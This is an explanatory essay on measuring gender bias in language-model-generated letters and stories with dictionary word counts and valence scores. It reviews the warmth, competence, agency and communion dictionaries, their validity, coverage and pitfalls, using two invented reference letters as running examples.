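# Measuring gender bias in generated text with word counts and valence scores, and how far such measures can be trusted

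## What the scores measure and what counts as gender bias

A common way to look for gender bias in text written by a language model is to count how often words from a dictionary, here a fixed list of words sorted into categories, appear in texts about women and in texts about men. The usual categories are warmth and competence, or the closely related pair communion (care, cooperation, relationships) and agency (goals, achievement, influence). A variant scores each word by its valence, meaning how pleasant people find it, and averages the scores over the text. Both methods take few resources, anyone can rerun them, and they work as well on sixty thousand texts as on sixty, but it is much less clear what the resulting numbers mean.

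Two invented reference letters are enough to see how the counting goes.

> Letter A: Anna is a warm and caring colleague. She helps others and is never arrogant.
>
> Letter B: James is an ambitious leader. He attacks hard problems and defeats them.

Counted by eye, letter A has three communal words out of fourteen (warm, caring, helps), or 21%, and no agentic ones. Letter B has four agentic words out of twelve (ambitious, leader, attacks, defeats), or 33%, and no communal ones. Real letters have much lower proportions of these words. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) scored 624 recommendation letters in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, and communal adjectives averaged 0.69% of the words and agentic adjectives 0.81%. At those rates a 500-word letter contains three or four of each, so its score depends on just a few words.

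### Where the method comes from

Psychologists were inferring states of mind from word choice long before computers could count the words. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *From Text to Thought*, trace the practice to Freud's interest in slips of the tongue and to Gordon Allport, who counted words in a dictionary to find the structure of personality. The best-known modern tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), reports what percentage of a text's words fall into each of its preset categories. Jackson and colleagues see this simplicity as both a strength and a weakness, since a percentage does not show whether the writer was being ironic or whom a word was about.

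The use of word counts to study gender grew out of research on recommendation letters. In 2003 Frances Trix and Carolyn Psenka analysed over 300 letters for medical faculty posts and reported that letters for men were longer and had more "standout" adjectives such as "superb". Madera and colleagues wanted a method that depended less on the researcher's reading, so they used LIWC and their own lists of communal and agentic words to analyse letters for 194 applicants to a psychology department. Letters for women had more communal adjectives and letters for men had more agentic ones, even after the analysis controlled for publications, honours and teaching.

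In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model. In their opening example, ChatGPT's letter for Kelly calls her a "well-liked member" of the academic community, while its letter for Joseph calls him a "natural leader". For the largest recent study, *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) ran dictionary counts over more than 62,000 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son.

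### From a count to a verdict

The seven matches in letters A and B are weak evidence that the model that wrote them is biased.

The count assumes that each match has the sense that put the word on the list. But letter A uses "arrogant" only to say that Anna isn't. "Attacks" would fit on a list of hostile words, but here it describes how James deals with problems, not how he treats people.

Calling a text warmer because it has more communal words is an inference. In the terms of Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), warmth is a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and the word count is an operationalization, an observable stand-in. Using the stand-in assumes that the words describe the person in question and that a reader would form the matching impression. These assumptions seem safe enough for a short reference letter but less safe for a story. Muthukumarana and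 colleagues count words across all the characters, and the child who hears the story need not be the child in it, so they interpret their results as shifts in the story's language and make no claims about the protagonist.

A difference between two letters can't by itself show that a model is biased, because the gender cue may not have caused it. A model will write a different letter each time it is given the same prompt. In five repeated rounds of stories from GPT-4.1, the difference in agency words between sons and daughters changed sign between rounds, while the difference in communal words kept the same direction throughout.

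The last step, from "the model writes differently about women and men" to "the model is biased", requires a value judgment that the difference should not be there, and counting cannot establish that.

### Why warmth and competence

The two dimensions, warmth and competence, come from social psychology. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed that people who meet a member of another group want to know whether that person means well (warmth) and can act on those intentions (competence). According to their stereotype content model, stereotypes follow from social position: people see high-status groups as competent, and groups they feel they are competing with as lacking warmth. They therefore see low-status groups that compete with nobody as warm but not competent. Elderly people, disabled people and housewives are the standard examples.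 Fiske and colleagues argue that this mixture benefits higher-status groups, because the perceived lack of competence justifies the group's subordinate place and the praise for warmth encourages the group to accept it. Career women and feminists are stereotyped as competent but cold. In the first full survey, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups on nine traits, based on how American society views each group rather than on their own opinions, and the groups spread out across both dimensions.

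People rate women in general very favourably, but mostly on communal qualities, a finding psychologists call the "women are wonderful" effect. Letter A fits this pattern because it is pleasant but praises Anna only for her kindness. A score based only on how pleasant the words are could put her level with James or ahead of him, and would not show that her letter mentions no other strengths.

Madera and colleagues brought agency and communion into the letter studies from social role theory, which traces gender stereotypes to the historical division of labour. According to the theory, people expect men to be assertive and independent, and women to be kind and helpful, because the jobs each did called for those traits. Agency and communion only partly overlap with competence and warmth. For example, "confident" and "competitive" are on Fiske's competence scale, and many researchers would class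 both as agency. Later work often splits competence into ability and assertiveness, and warmth into sociability and morality, which helps distinguish the concepts.

In *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) tested whether a theory previously tested with questionnaires about groups also applies to words. They used word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers learned from its use. They took words that crowd workers had offered as stereotypes of 24 groups and plotted each group by warmth and competence. Two thirds of the groups landed in the quadrant that the survey research predicts, and some of the misses looked sensible (for example, "gentleman" came out warmer than "male"). This is decent support for using the two dimensions to summarize stereotype words, but it doesn't show whether a particular dictionary gives valid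 scores for a particular letter.

### Different, stereotyped, harmful

People who report word counts often treat three claims as one: that the texts differ by gender, that the difference follows a stereotype, and that the difference harms someone. A study can easily have evidence for one of these claims but not the next.

Differences by gender are easy to detect. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes classifiers that guessed applicants' gender from real letters with up to 68% accuracy after the researchers had removed explicit gender cues, so the letters still differed by gender in other ways. The accuracy figure alone does not show whether those differences are insults, compliments or research topics.

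Wan and colleagues build their definition of bias in language style at this level. They score each letter for a property, such as the share of sentences that are agentic, and compute a t-statistic:

t = (mean for men − mean for women) / √(s²ₘ/nₘ + s²_w/n_w)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of letters for each gender. Bias exists if the difference is statistically significant. (Their text says that a small value indicates bias, which is true of the p-value and not of t.) The trouble is that n sits in the denominator of the denominator. Generate four times as many letters and the same gap gives roughly twice the t, so with enough letters almost any gap becomes "bias". Significance is a fine test of whether a difference is there at all. It makes a poor definition of a wrong.

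A gender difference follows a stereotype only if it goes in the direction the stereotype predicts, and the evaluator should name that direction beforehand. In the bedtime stories, agency words were 8.5% more frequent for sons and communal words 6.7% less frequent, both as the stereotype predicts. Words for high morality were also 1.7% more frequent for sons. That difference is statistically solid but goes against the stereotype, since morality is part of warmth and Muthukumarana and colleagues put it on the daughters' side of their stereotype contrast. Recommendation letters written by people also contain differences that go against the stereotype. Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations*, found some form of "brilliant" in 8.6% of particle physics letters about women and 3.4% of those about men.

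Studies of bias in language systems usually lack evidence of harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on such bias and classifies their motives and methods. It distinguishes allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four had a technique for measuring it. A typical paper mentioned résumé filtering and measured something else.

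The same complaint applies to the letter studies. Wan and colleagues warn that biased letters could damage women's chances of success, but they measure the formality, positivity and agency of sentences. They take the connection between the two from earlier research on human-written letters. This is reasonable, but whether the connection holds is a separate empirical question.

Blodgett and colleagues ask that anyone who calls a behaviour biased state why it is harmful, in what ways, and to whom. An evaluator of letters A and B could say that they harm women who apply for research jobs, because hiring committees give more weight to ambition than to kindness. This is a claim of allocational harm, and it needs evidence about committees. Or the evaluator could say that a model which keeps describing women as helpers repeats a stereotype that limits them, even if no one loses a job over it. This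 is a representational harm, which Blodgett and colleagues insist counts in its own right. Fraser and colleagues make the related point that even flattering stereotypes impose roles that people may not want or be able to fill.

Gender bias can also disadvantage boys. Words for high sociability were 14.4% less frequent in stories for sons, and someone who thinks boys should hear about friendship as much as girls do could reasonably consider this unfair to boys.

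"Gender bias" can also refer to a property of single statements. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) define it as systematic, unequal treatment based on gender. They had 20 annotators compare statements in sets of four and pick the most and least biased, which gave each statement a degree of bias. A word count cannot provide a comparable measure for a single text. Most readers would see no bias in letter A on its own; any problem shows up when Anna's letters repeatedly resemble A and James's resemble B. When a dictionary score and a human rating disagree, it is worth first checking whether they measured the same thing.

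### Different from what?

Every bias score also needs a baseline, and two are in common use.

One standard is equal treatment. If two prompts are identical except for the gender cue, nothing in them bears on whether Anna is kinder than James, so the resulting texts should have the same rate of communal words on average. The evaluator needs no outside collection of texts, and the target is a difference of zero. Muthukumarana and colleagues adopt a softer version: when a child's interests are unspecified, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the capabilities, activities or roles in the story. That principle leaves room for variation and real personalization, so a nonzero difference in word rates does not by itself violate it. Equal treatment is harder to apply when users paste in their own CVs, because real people differ. It also doesn't cover quality, so a model that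 writes equally weak letters for everyone would meet the standard.

The other baseline is what people write. Anyone who asks a model for a reference letter would otherwise have written one, so the practical question is whether the model's letters treat women worse than the letters they replace. A model with half the gender gap of human writers would fail the equal-treatment standard but still be an improvement. I think this is the better baseline for deciding whether to deploy a letter-writing tool.

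This question is also much harder to answer, because human letters show no single pattern. The psychology letters from 1998 to 2006 showed the communal and agentic gaps. Bernstein and colleagues applied the standard communal and agentic word lists to 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017, for physics jobs at Fermilab and social science jobs at Cornell, and found no gap in either field. A model with a modest gap could therefore look less biased than the writers of the psychology letters but more biased than the writers of the later ones. Human letters also describe real people. Madera and colleagues say their data cannot show whether male and female applicants behaved differently, writers saw them differently, or writers just felt more comfortable praising a woman's kindness. And if the human letters were prejudiced, a model that reproduced their pattern perfectly would be judged unbiased.

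Better statistics will not settle which baseline to use because, as Jacobs and Wallach explain, fairness is a contested construct with several defensible meanings that conflict. Their example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones; the vendor replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the underlying rates of reoffending differ, no such score can satisfy both standards, so the dispute was about values even though it looked mathematical. Choosing a baseline for gender bias is also a value judgment, and an evaluator should make it openly. Equal treatment is the natural default for matched prompts, since they differ only in the gender cue, but that baseline can't support a claim that the model is worse than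 people.

### Ways a score can be valid

After stating the concept and the baseline, researchers still need to check construct validity, which is whether the number measures the concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, five of which matter most for word counts.

| Validity | What it asks | With letters A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Does the score cover the whole concept and nothing else? | A list made only of adjectives catches "warm" and "caring" and misses "helps" |
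| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Readers who compare the letters should find Anna's warmer |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other concept by accident? | "Colleague" and "others" might raise a warmth score just by mentioning people |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? | Hiring ratings of the two letters, if raters care about these traits |
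| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | A developer could swap "caring" for "capable" and fix the count alone |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and require critical argument to support it. They also ask for reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar outputs, but a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing.

Several of these already fail in the recommendation letters. On content, Bernstein and colleagues point out that a long list can hide differences that cancel out: if writers call women creative more often and men innovative more often, the total doesn't change. So they also started from words whose use differed by gender and kept those that two of the researchers, who did not know which gender each word favoured, judged to be endorsements. Nine of the eleven remaining terms in physics favoured men, while twelve of the sixteen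 in social science favoured women. Because the search started from words that differed by gender, the existence of differences proves little. Their lopsided direction is informative, though, and the fixed communal and agentic lists had missed it in the same letters.

Discriminant validity is a problem for the social category that Madera and colleagues took from LIWC, which includes "family", "children" and "colleagues". A letter for a woman who studies families would score as communal even if it called her ruthless. Bernstein and colleagues excluded "family" and "neuroscience" because they thought these words were more likely to reflect a candidate's subfield than the writer's opinion.

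A test of convergent validity checks whether different measures of the same concept agree. Madera and colleagues measured agency in two ways, with a short list of adjectives and with a broad composite of LIWC categories that counted words like "know", "do" and "think". Men scored higher on the adjectives but not on the composite. Agreement can mislead more than a visible disagreement like this one. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS would probably correlate well with other scores that also use arrests as a stand-in for crime, and the correlation would hide the flaw they share. Two dictionaries built from the same seed words would agree for much the same reason.

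## Choosing a dictionary of warmth, competence, agency or communion

Two dictionaries labelled "warmth" can contain quite different words. Most of the difference comes from how their makers chose the words, so it helps to know how a dictionary was compiled before using it.

### Growing a list from seed words

Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021), in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, wanted a list that would cover whatever words people use to describe a social group. They began with words that earlier researchers had used to measure stereotypes and added the antonym of each, which gave them 341 seed words. For example, "friendly" and "unfriendly" are seeds for sociability, and "moral" and "immoral" are seeds for morality. Many of the seeds have several senses, so the researchers selected the relevant senses by hand, such as "warm" as applied to a person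 rather than a room.

Nicolas and colleagues did most of the remaining work with software, which followed links in WordNet, a database that connects each sense of an English word to its synonyms, antonyms and other relatives. They also added some topics that the seeds had missed, and ended up with 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries. Many of the dictionaries cover subjects such as health, work and clothing. Four of the 28 are relevant here, two for warmth (sociability and morality) and two for competence (ability and assertiveness).

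| Dictionary | Words | High end | Low end | Correlation with readers of obituaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sociability | 1,210 | 505 | 430 | 0.34 |
| Morality | 2,523 | 477 | 1,865 | 0.26 |
| Ability | 999 | 611 | 303 | 0.39 |
| Assertiveness | 774 | 453 | 269 | 0.29 |

"High" and "low" are the two ends of a dimension and do not mean good and bad. For example, "aggressive" is an unpleasant word but is at the high end of assertiveness. Some words have no clear direction, so the high and low columns don't add up to the total. The morality list has almost four times as many low words as high ones, so it is better suited to detecting accusations than praise, which makes up most of a reference letter.

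The dictionaries yield two scores for a text. Prevalence is how many of its words belong to a dimension at all. Direction is the balance between the two ends:

direction = (high matches − low matches) / all matches

The two scores can give different results. Americans rate doctors and nurses about equally high on both warmth and competence, but when they describe the two jobs in their own words, they mention warmth more for nurses and competence more for doctors. An evaluator who reported only direction would miss the pattern in letters A and B, where the model praises both people but for different things.

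Nicolas and colleagues tested the dictionaries against people's judgments. In one study, 251 participants described social groups in single words and then rated the same groups on five-point scales. The direction of their warmth words correlated 0.36 with their warmth ratings, and the correlation for competence was 0.30. Another test used text more like reference letters. Two readers rated the people described in 500 newspaper obituaries, and the last column of the table gives the correlation between the readers' average rating and the direction score.

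Those correlations are modest. The sociability score, with a correlation of 0.34, accounts for about 12% of the variation in the readers' ratings. The correlations are low partly because the readers often disagreed with each other. The reliability of their average ratings ranged from 0.28 for assertiveness to 0.51 for ability. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of that reliability, which raises all four to roughly 0.5. A measure of that quality can detect an average difference over many letters, provided its errors don't themselves depend on gender, but it is far too noisy to judge a single letter.

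In a third test, 245 people looked at six random words from a dictionary and said what they had in common. They mostly named the right theme, except with the sociability and assertiveness dictionaries, whose words seemed to them nearly as much about emotion as about the intended theme. An emotional text may therefore score as sociable or assertive even if it describes nobody that way.

Automatic expansion also adds some odd words. The morality dictionary includes "setup" in the sense of framing someone for a crime, but scientists often write about experimental setups. Fraser and colleagues, who used the expanded lists to test their own method, print a sample in which "brother" and "fun" are sociable words and "follow" is a low-agency word. If a referee writes "I follow her work closely", the sentence would therefore add to the count of low-agency words used about her.

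Anyone who uses these dictionaries should also report the version and procedure, because two teams could use the same package and get different scores for the same letter. Nicolas and colleagues distribute the dictionaries in SADCAT, a package for the programming language R. SADCAT's *Dictionaries* (2024), the documentation for the main table, describes 13,930 entries, each marked for whether it belongs to each dictionary and as high, neutral or low. The package's *Text Coding Example Guide* uses a slightly different procedure from the 2021 paper because the new one works better on answers longer than two words.

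### Lists that judges build by hand

Agnieszka Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues published dictionaries of agency and communion in 2019, calling them the Big Two dictionaries after psychologists' nickname for the two dimensions. They followed the procedure behind LIWC, in which up to eight judges expand a list by hand over several stages. Nicolas and colleagues describe the Big Two dictionaries as narrower than their own because they list only the high end of each dimension and do not divide agency or communion into facets. Nicolas and colleagues also report some evidence that the dictionaries are valid, since the communion list agrees with LIWC's list of affiliation words and both lists agree with the stereotypes of social groups in a media source.

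Nicolas and colleagues compared their warmth and competence dictionaries with the Big Two dictionaries of agency and communion by averaging the word vectors in each list and computing the cosine similarity of the averages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Their competence dictionary was closest to agency, at 0.61, and their warmth dictionary was closest to communion, at 0.57. But warmth was almost as close to LIWC's list of power words (0.56), and their own warmth and competence dictionaries had a similarity of 0.90 to each other. Words that describe people tend to score as similar on this measure, so the absolute numbers mean little. The rankings came out as expected, but a margin of 0.01 is weak evidence for treating warmth and communion scores as interchangeable.

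Some researchers use general LIWC categories instead of the specialised lists, with "family" and "friend" for warmth and "work" and "achievement" for competence. These categories served as a stopgap before the specialised lists existed. They mix the trait with the topic. The affiliation list also includes "friend" and "friendly" but not "enemy" or "unfriendly".

The shortest lists in use come from studies with other purposes. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan (2017) studied bias in word vectors using eight career words, such as "salary" and "office", and eight family words, such as "parents" and "wedding". These words name topics rather than character traits. Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay (2011) used about forty masculine and forty feminine words, many of them traits, to study job advertisements. The labels "masculine" and "feminine" refer to gender stereotypes,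 and the feminine list includes "whin*" and "nag" as well as "warm*", so a high feminine score is not a measure of warmth.

### Asking people to rate every word

Mohammad (2025), in *Words of Warmth*, used the most laborious method and had people rate more than 26,000 English words. Annotators, about 69% of them in the United States, rated how strongly each word is associated with trustworthiness and, separately, with sociability, on a scale from −3 to 3. Mohammad asked for at least nine ratings per word and discarded all ratings from anyone who scored below 80% on questions with known answers. A word's score is the average of its ratings.

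The warmth score is whichever of the sociability and trust scores is further from zero. "Uplifting" has 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth is 3. This follows from the theory, in which a person can seem warm by being either kind or honest. But it gives some entries odd scores. Raters found "epidemiologist" very trustworthy (2.36) and slightly unsociable (−0.71), so it counts as warm in the combined list.

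The ratings are very consistent. Mohammad split the annotators of each word into two random halves, computed scores from each half, and repeated this a thousand times. The two sets of scores correlated at between 0.94 and 0.97. This shows only that another crowd of similar people would give the words similar scores. The paper has no equivalent of the obituary study to test whether readers find a text warmer when it contains more of the warm words. In its case studies of posts on X, words near terms for men lean towards competence and words near terms for women towards warmth, with "grandfather" as an exception. This pattern matches the stereotype, which is encouraging, but nobody checked the posts by reading them.

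Mohammad is sceptical of expanding word lists automatically, because near-synonyms such as "skinny" and "slender" can carry very different associations. He also cites a 2024 study by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, which found that the expanded Nicolas lists did not capture warmth and competence well. The obituary results suggest that the lists capture something, and both findings are compatible with lists that have a usable signal but include many unsuitable words.

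Word lists based on human ratings also include irrelevant words. Raters judged many inanimate objects moderately unsociable, and only 10.5% of the words were rated neither warm nor cold. In Mohammad's printed random sample, "sundeck" has a warmth of 1.88, "bikini" 1.38, "cardamom" 1.12, "bacteria" −2.11 and "varicella", the medical name for chickenpox, −1.62. Each mention of bacteria or varicella in a reference letter for an infectious disease researcher would therefore count as a cold word. Mohammad advises users to correct or remove entries that have a different meaning in a specialised field. Doing this for reference letters would take a long afternoon and be well worth it.

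Mohammad took the ratings in the competence column from the dominance ratings in his earlier NRC VAD lexicon, treating the two as the same thing. In his data on X, posts that mention doctors score lower on competence than posts that mention nurses, and he explains this by people's lack of control in situations such as not having access to a doctor. That explanation makes sense for dominance but has little to do with whether doctors know what they are doing. A letter can praise a careful and knowledgeable chemist without making her sound powerful, and the ability list from Nicolas and colleagues is a better choice for an evaluator interested in that kind of praise.

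According to Mohammad's page for the lexicon, *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* (2025), it is free for research and education, but other uses require a commercial licence, and users may not pass the data on. A company that audits its own model with the lexicon needs that licence and can't publish the entries alongside its results.

### Membership, stems, facets and poles

The SADCAT and Big Two lists record only membership. "Sociable" and "extroverted" count equally as sociable words, although the first is a much better example of the concept. Graded ratings preserve that difference. In his own analyses, Mohammad counts words rated 1.5 or above as warm and words rated −1.5 or below as cold, ignores the rest, and subtracts the percentage of cold words from the percentage of warm ones. This reduces the ratings to membership again, but the evaluator can change the cut-off. At 1.5, "sundeck"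 still counts as warm, but "bikini" and "cardamom" do not. If a gender gap disappears when the cut-off goes from 1.5 to 2, it depended on words that raters found only mildly warm.

A neutral text can score above zero. The average word in Mohammad's lexicon has a warmth of about zero, but 3.1 million posts from the United States and Canada averaged 0.50 on the warmth measure for whole texts, because people use many warm words in ordinary writing. So a positive score for Anna's letter can't be interpreted without another letter to compare it with.

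A dictionary that lists stems instead of whole words can produce many false matches. A stem ends in an asterisk that stands for any ending. Nicolas and colleagues give the example of "commun\*", which is meant to catch "communion" but also catches "communist", "communicate" and "communicable", so a mention of communicable diseases would count towards communion. "Respon\*", on the feminine list for job advertisements, matches both "responsible" and "response". The fix is to expand each stem into the words that occur in the texts and remove the wrong ones. Nicolas and colleagues did this with the 2,500 most frequent words of English before comparing the Big Two lists with their own.

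A dictionary of whole words that lists "help" will miss "helps" unless the software first reduces every word to its base form, a step called lemmatization. Lemmatization shrinks the sociability dictionary from 1,210 entries to 1,148 because some entries are forms of the same word. If the evaluator lemmatizes only the dictionary or only the texts, some words won't match.

The bedtime stories illustrate why it can help to score facets separately. The gender gaps in sociability and morality ran in opposite directions, so a single warmth score would have hidden the smaller gap, in morality. But each facet has fewer matching words than the broad dimension, so its score is noisier. In a set of thirty letters, only the broad dimension may have enough matches to score reliably.

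Lists with only a high end can't distinguish a cold text from one that doesn't discuss warmth. This may not matter much for reference letters, since referees rarely call anyone cruel, but it matters a great deal for stories with villains. Adding low words introduces other errors. Suppose a dictionary has "arrogant", "attacks" and "defeats" at the low end of warmth. Letter A, about Anna, then has three high matches and one low one, which gives a direction of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Letter B, about James, has two low matches and no high ones, which gives −1. The three low matches criticise nobody, but they halve Anna's score and give James the lowest score possible.

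### How much of the vocabulary a list covers

A word count misses any word that is not in its dictionary. In a survey, 201 Americans described 20 social groups in single words. The 341 seed words that Nicolas and colleagues started from matched 20% of the answers. Their expanded dictionaries matched 77% of those answers and 84% of the answers from a new set of participants.

The 84% is too high as an estimate for warmth and competence alone, because it includes matches in all 28 dictionaries. Descriptions of a group as religious or sick, for example, raised it. The new participants also described the same groups as before.

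Ostrow and Lopez (2025) report a less favourable number in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*. They asked 97 people and three language models for keywords about seven groups, including women, men, bisexual people and nonbinary people. The Nicolas categories for warmth and competence covered 45% of the distinct words in the responses.

The 84% and 45% coverage figures are not directly comparable, because Ostrow and Lopez used four categories instead of 28 and counted each distinct word once, however many people gave it. Common words are more likely to be on a list than rare ones, so counting this way gives lower coverage. The original seed words, for example, matched 20% of all answers but only 6% of the distinct words. Still, 45% coverage means that a large part of the vocabulary for these groups lies outside the four lists, either because the lists are incomplete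 or because people were not talking about warmth or competence at all.

A word on the list can also have connotations that the score misses. For the minority groups, the keywords included "courageous", "brave" and "resilient". These count as competence, so a model that always called gay men brave would get a good competence score. But Ostrow and Lopez point out that these words also allude to a history of discrimination.

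Low coverage adds noise to a gender comparison, and it distorts the comparison if the missing words are more common in texts about one gender. To check for this, researchers can take a sample of the generated letters, list the most frequent adjectives, nouns and verbs that the dictionary did not match, separately for women and men, and compare the two lists. If "trailblazing" appears forty times for men but rarely for women, and is not in the dictionary, the measured agency gap is too small.

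The invented letters show how many relevant words a short list can miss that a reader would catch. Ostrow and Lopez list eleven warmth words and eleven competence words that they collected from earlier stereotype research for use in questionnaires. The table compares the counts from their lists with the count by eye and the counts from the two short lists described earlier.

| Method | Letter A (Anna) | Letter B (James) |
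| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting by eye | 3 communal (warm, caring, helps) | 4 agentic (ambitious, leader, attacks, defeats) |
| 22 warmth and competence words | 1 warmth (warm) | none |
| Words from job advertisements | 1 feminine (warm) | 2 masculine (ambitious, leader) |
| Career and family words | none | none |

Anna scores slightly higher than James on warmth with the 22 trait words, and they score the same on competence. The job-advertisement words put James ahead in agency again, because they include stems for "ambitious" and "leader". The two letters score the same on the career and family words. Scoring a thousand letters would not fill the gaps in these lists. If "leader" is the word a model uses most often to praise men, the 22 trait words will still not count it.

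For English letters and stories, the four facets from Nicolas and colleagues are a reasonable first choice. They separate qualities that gender stereotypes tend to separate, they include words for both the high and low ends of each facet, and their scores are at least somewhat related to what readers think of the person in a text. Words of Warmth is a good second measure of sociability and trust because its scores come from raters and not from WordNet. If both show the same gap, it is unlikely to be the result of a few bad entries in one of them. An evaluator should choose the lists and remove topic words before seeing the gender difference, because with so many versions and cut-offs available, it would be easy to find one that gives the desired answer.

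### Scoring words that are on no list

Word vectors offer a way around gaps in coverage. Fraser and colleagues, whose plot of stereotyped groups relied on this method, start by averaging the vectors of all the warm seed words from Nicolas and colleagues, and do the same for the cold, competent and incompetent ones. The difference between the warm and cold averages gives a direction in the vector space that runs from cold to warm, and another such difference runs from incompetent to competent. The method then approximates the vector x of any new word by a mixture of the two directions:

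x ≈ a · (warm − cold) + b · (competent − incompetent)

Here a is the word's warmth score and b is its competence score. Any word with a vector gets a score, even if it is not on a word list.

To validate the method, Fraser and colleagues took 3,159 words from the expanded Nicolas dictionaries, left out the seeds, and checked whether each word's score was on the correct side of zero. The best set of vectors was correct for 85.0% of words on warmth and 85.8% on competence. The worst set for warmth, which came from Twitter, was correct for 72.8%.

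About 70% of the warmth words in the expanded dictionaries are at the cold end, mainly because the list of immoral words is long, so a program that labelled every word cold would score about 70% on the full list. Compared with that baseline, 85% is a real improvement and 72.8% is hardly any. The test also checks each word only on the dimension it belongs to, so it can't detect whether the method scores competence as warmth. And because the test words were grown from the same seeds, agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

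Scoring every word has a drawback, because most words in a letter have nothing to do with warmth. Ostrow and Lopez therefore used a threshold to sort the keywords that the Nicolas lists didn't cover. They compared each keyword's vector with the average vector of their own warmth or competence words and accepted the keyword if the similarity was above 0.55. They chose 0.55 because it gave the best agreement with the Nicolas lists, so their method still depended on those lists.

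Word vectors may also bring gender bias into the measure, because they are learned from text in which people write about women and men differently. A word that writers mostly apply to women may get a higher warmth score because of the words that appear around it, and the measure would then contain some of the stereotype it is supposed to detect. Fraser and colleagues removed words such as "black" and "white" from their data partly because racial bias in the vectors could affect them. Researchers could remove "she" and "mother" just as easily, but there is no clean way to remove the gender associations of "bubbly". The same team later moved from single words to whole sentences in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text* (2022).

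### Asking a language model for the list

The quickest way to get a dictionary now is to ask a language model, which will produce hundreds of warm words in seconds. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of how many words in such a list belong there, although its lists contain words that name a group, such as "bride" and "groom", rather than traits.

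The researchers told GPT-4.1 what a good entry looks like (unambiguous, correctly spelled, no stereotypes such as "nurse" for women) and asked for 300 words, fifteen times for each gender. Removing duplicates left 1,154 female and 1,358 male terms. They also cleaned up an established list by hand, leaving 171 pairs, and the generated lists contained 80% of its female words and 84% of its male ones. With the same instructions, the open model Llama 3.3-70B produced only 53% and 54%, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

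A generated list can overlap heavily with a good list and still contain many bad entries. Görge and colleagues took the 324 pairs that were most frequent in their texts and had a person review them. The reviewer kept only 142, so more than half of these common pairs broke rules that had been in the prompt from the start. For example, the reviewer removed "manager", which the model had listed as a male word, because it applies to anyone. After the review, overlap with the established list dropped to about 56%, though the established words missing from the new list were rarer in the texts than the words it added.

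The review's main weakness is that a single annotator from the author team did it, so there is no measure of whether a second person would have kept the same 142 pairs. This would matter more for warmth and agency. People can mostly agree on whether "bride" refers to a woman, but whether "diligent" is agentic, communal or neither is a research question in psychology. The review would need at least two or three independent reviewers and a figure for their agreement.

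They measured how unequally their texts mention men and women, adding words to the list one pair at a time, starting with the most frequent. After about 30 words the result hardly changed, which is reassuring for anyone who has to review a list. Usage is probably spread more evenly across trait words than across pronouns and words like "man" and "woman", so a warmth list would need to be longer, but reviewers should still spend their time on the words that occur most.

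A generated list has a further drawback when the same language model also wrote the texts. The list will tend to contain words that the model uses often, so its coverage will look excellent, and anything the model leaves out of what counts as agentic will tend to be missing from both the list and the letters. It is safer to generate the list with a different model and compare it with a dictionary made by people.

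### Languages other than English

Nearly everything above is for English. Nicolas and colleagues include a Spanish version in SADCAT. They made it by linking each WordNet sense to the corresponding Spanish sense through BabelNet, a similar multilingual database. Translating senses avoids the worst mistakes of translating words, such as translating "warm" in "a warm colleague" as a word for temperature. They call the Spanish version preliminary and had not yet validated it.

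Mohammad lists human dominance ratings for Dutch (4,300 words) and German, which could be used to measure competence, with the same reservation as in English. He mentions no comparable warmth ratings in either language and names new languages as future work. His English ratings come mostly from Americans, and he acknowledges that in some cultures warmth and competence may not be the main dimensions on which people judge each other.

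Grammatical gender can also distort the counts. In Spanish, a generous woman is "generosa" and a generous man is "generoso". If the word list contains only the masculine form, which Spanish dictionaries print first, the software will count "generoso" and miss "generosa" unless it reduces both to the same base form. Letters that praise men and women equally would then show a large gender gap in warmth, with men scoring higher, contrary to the stereotype.

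## Scoring how positive the words are

A valence list gives each word a number for how pleasant it is, instead of a category, and a formula combines the numbers into a score for the whole text. Nearly every text contains some pleasant or unpleasant words, so valence scoring rarely finds no words to score, whereas a count of communal adjectives in a short letter is often zero. But a pleasant word raises the score whether it describes a person's kindness, their talent or the weather.

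### Where the ratings come from

The largest valence list for English is version 2 of the NRC Valence, Arousal and Dominance Lexicon, from the National Research Council of Canada, which has ratings for 55,001 terms, including 10,073 phrases (Mohammad, 2025, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*). Paid online workers, about 95% of them in the United States, rated the feelings people often associate with each term on a seven-point scale from very negative (−3) to very positive (3). Mohammad checked and averaged the ratings much as he did for Words of Warmth, then rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. In the same test with random halves of the raters, the valence scores correlated at 0.99.

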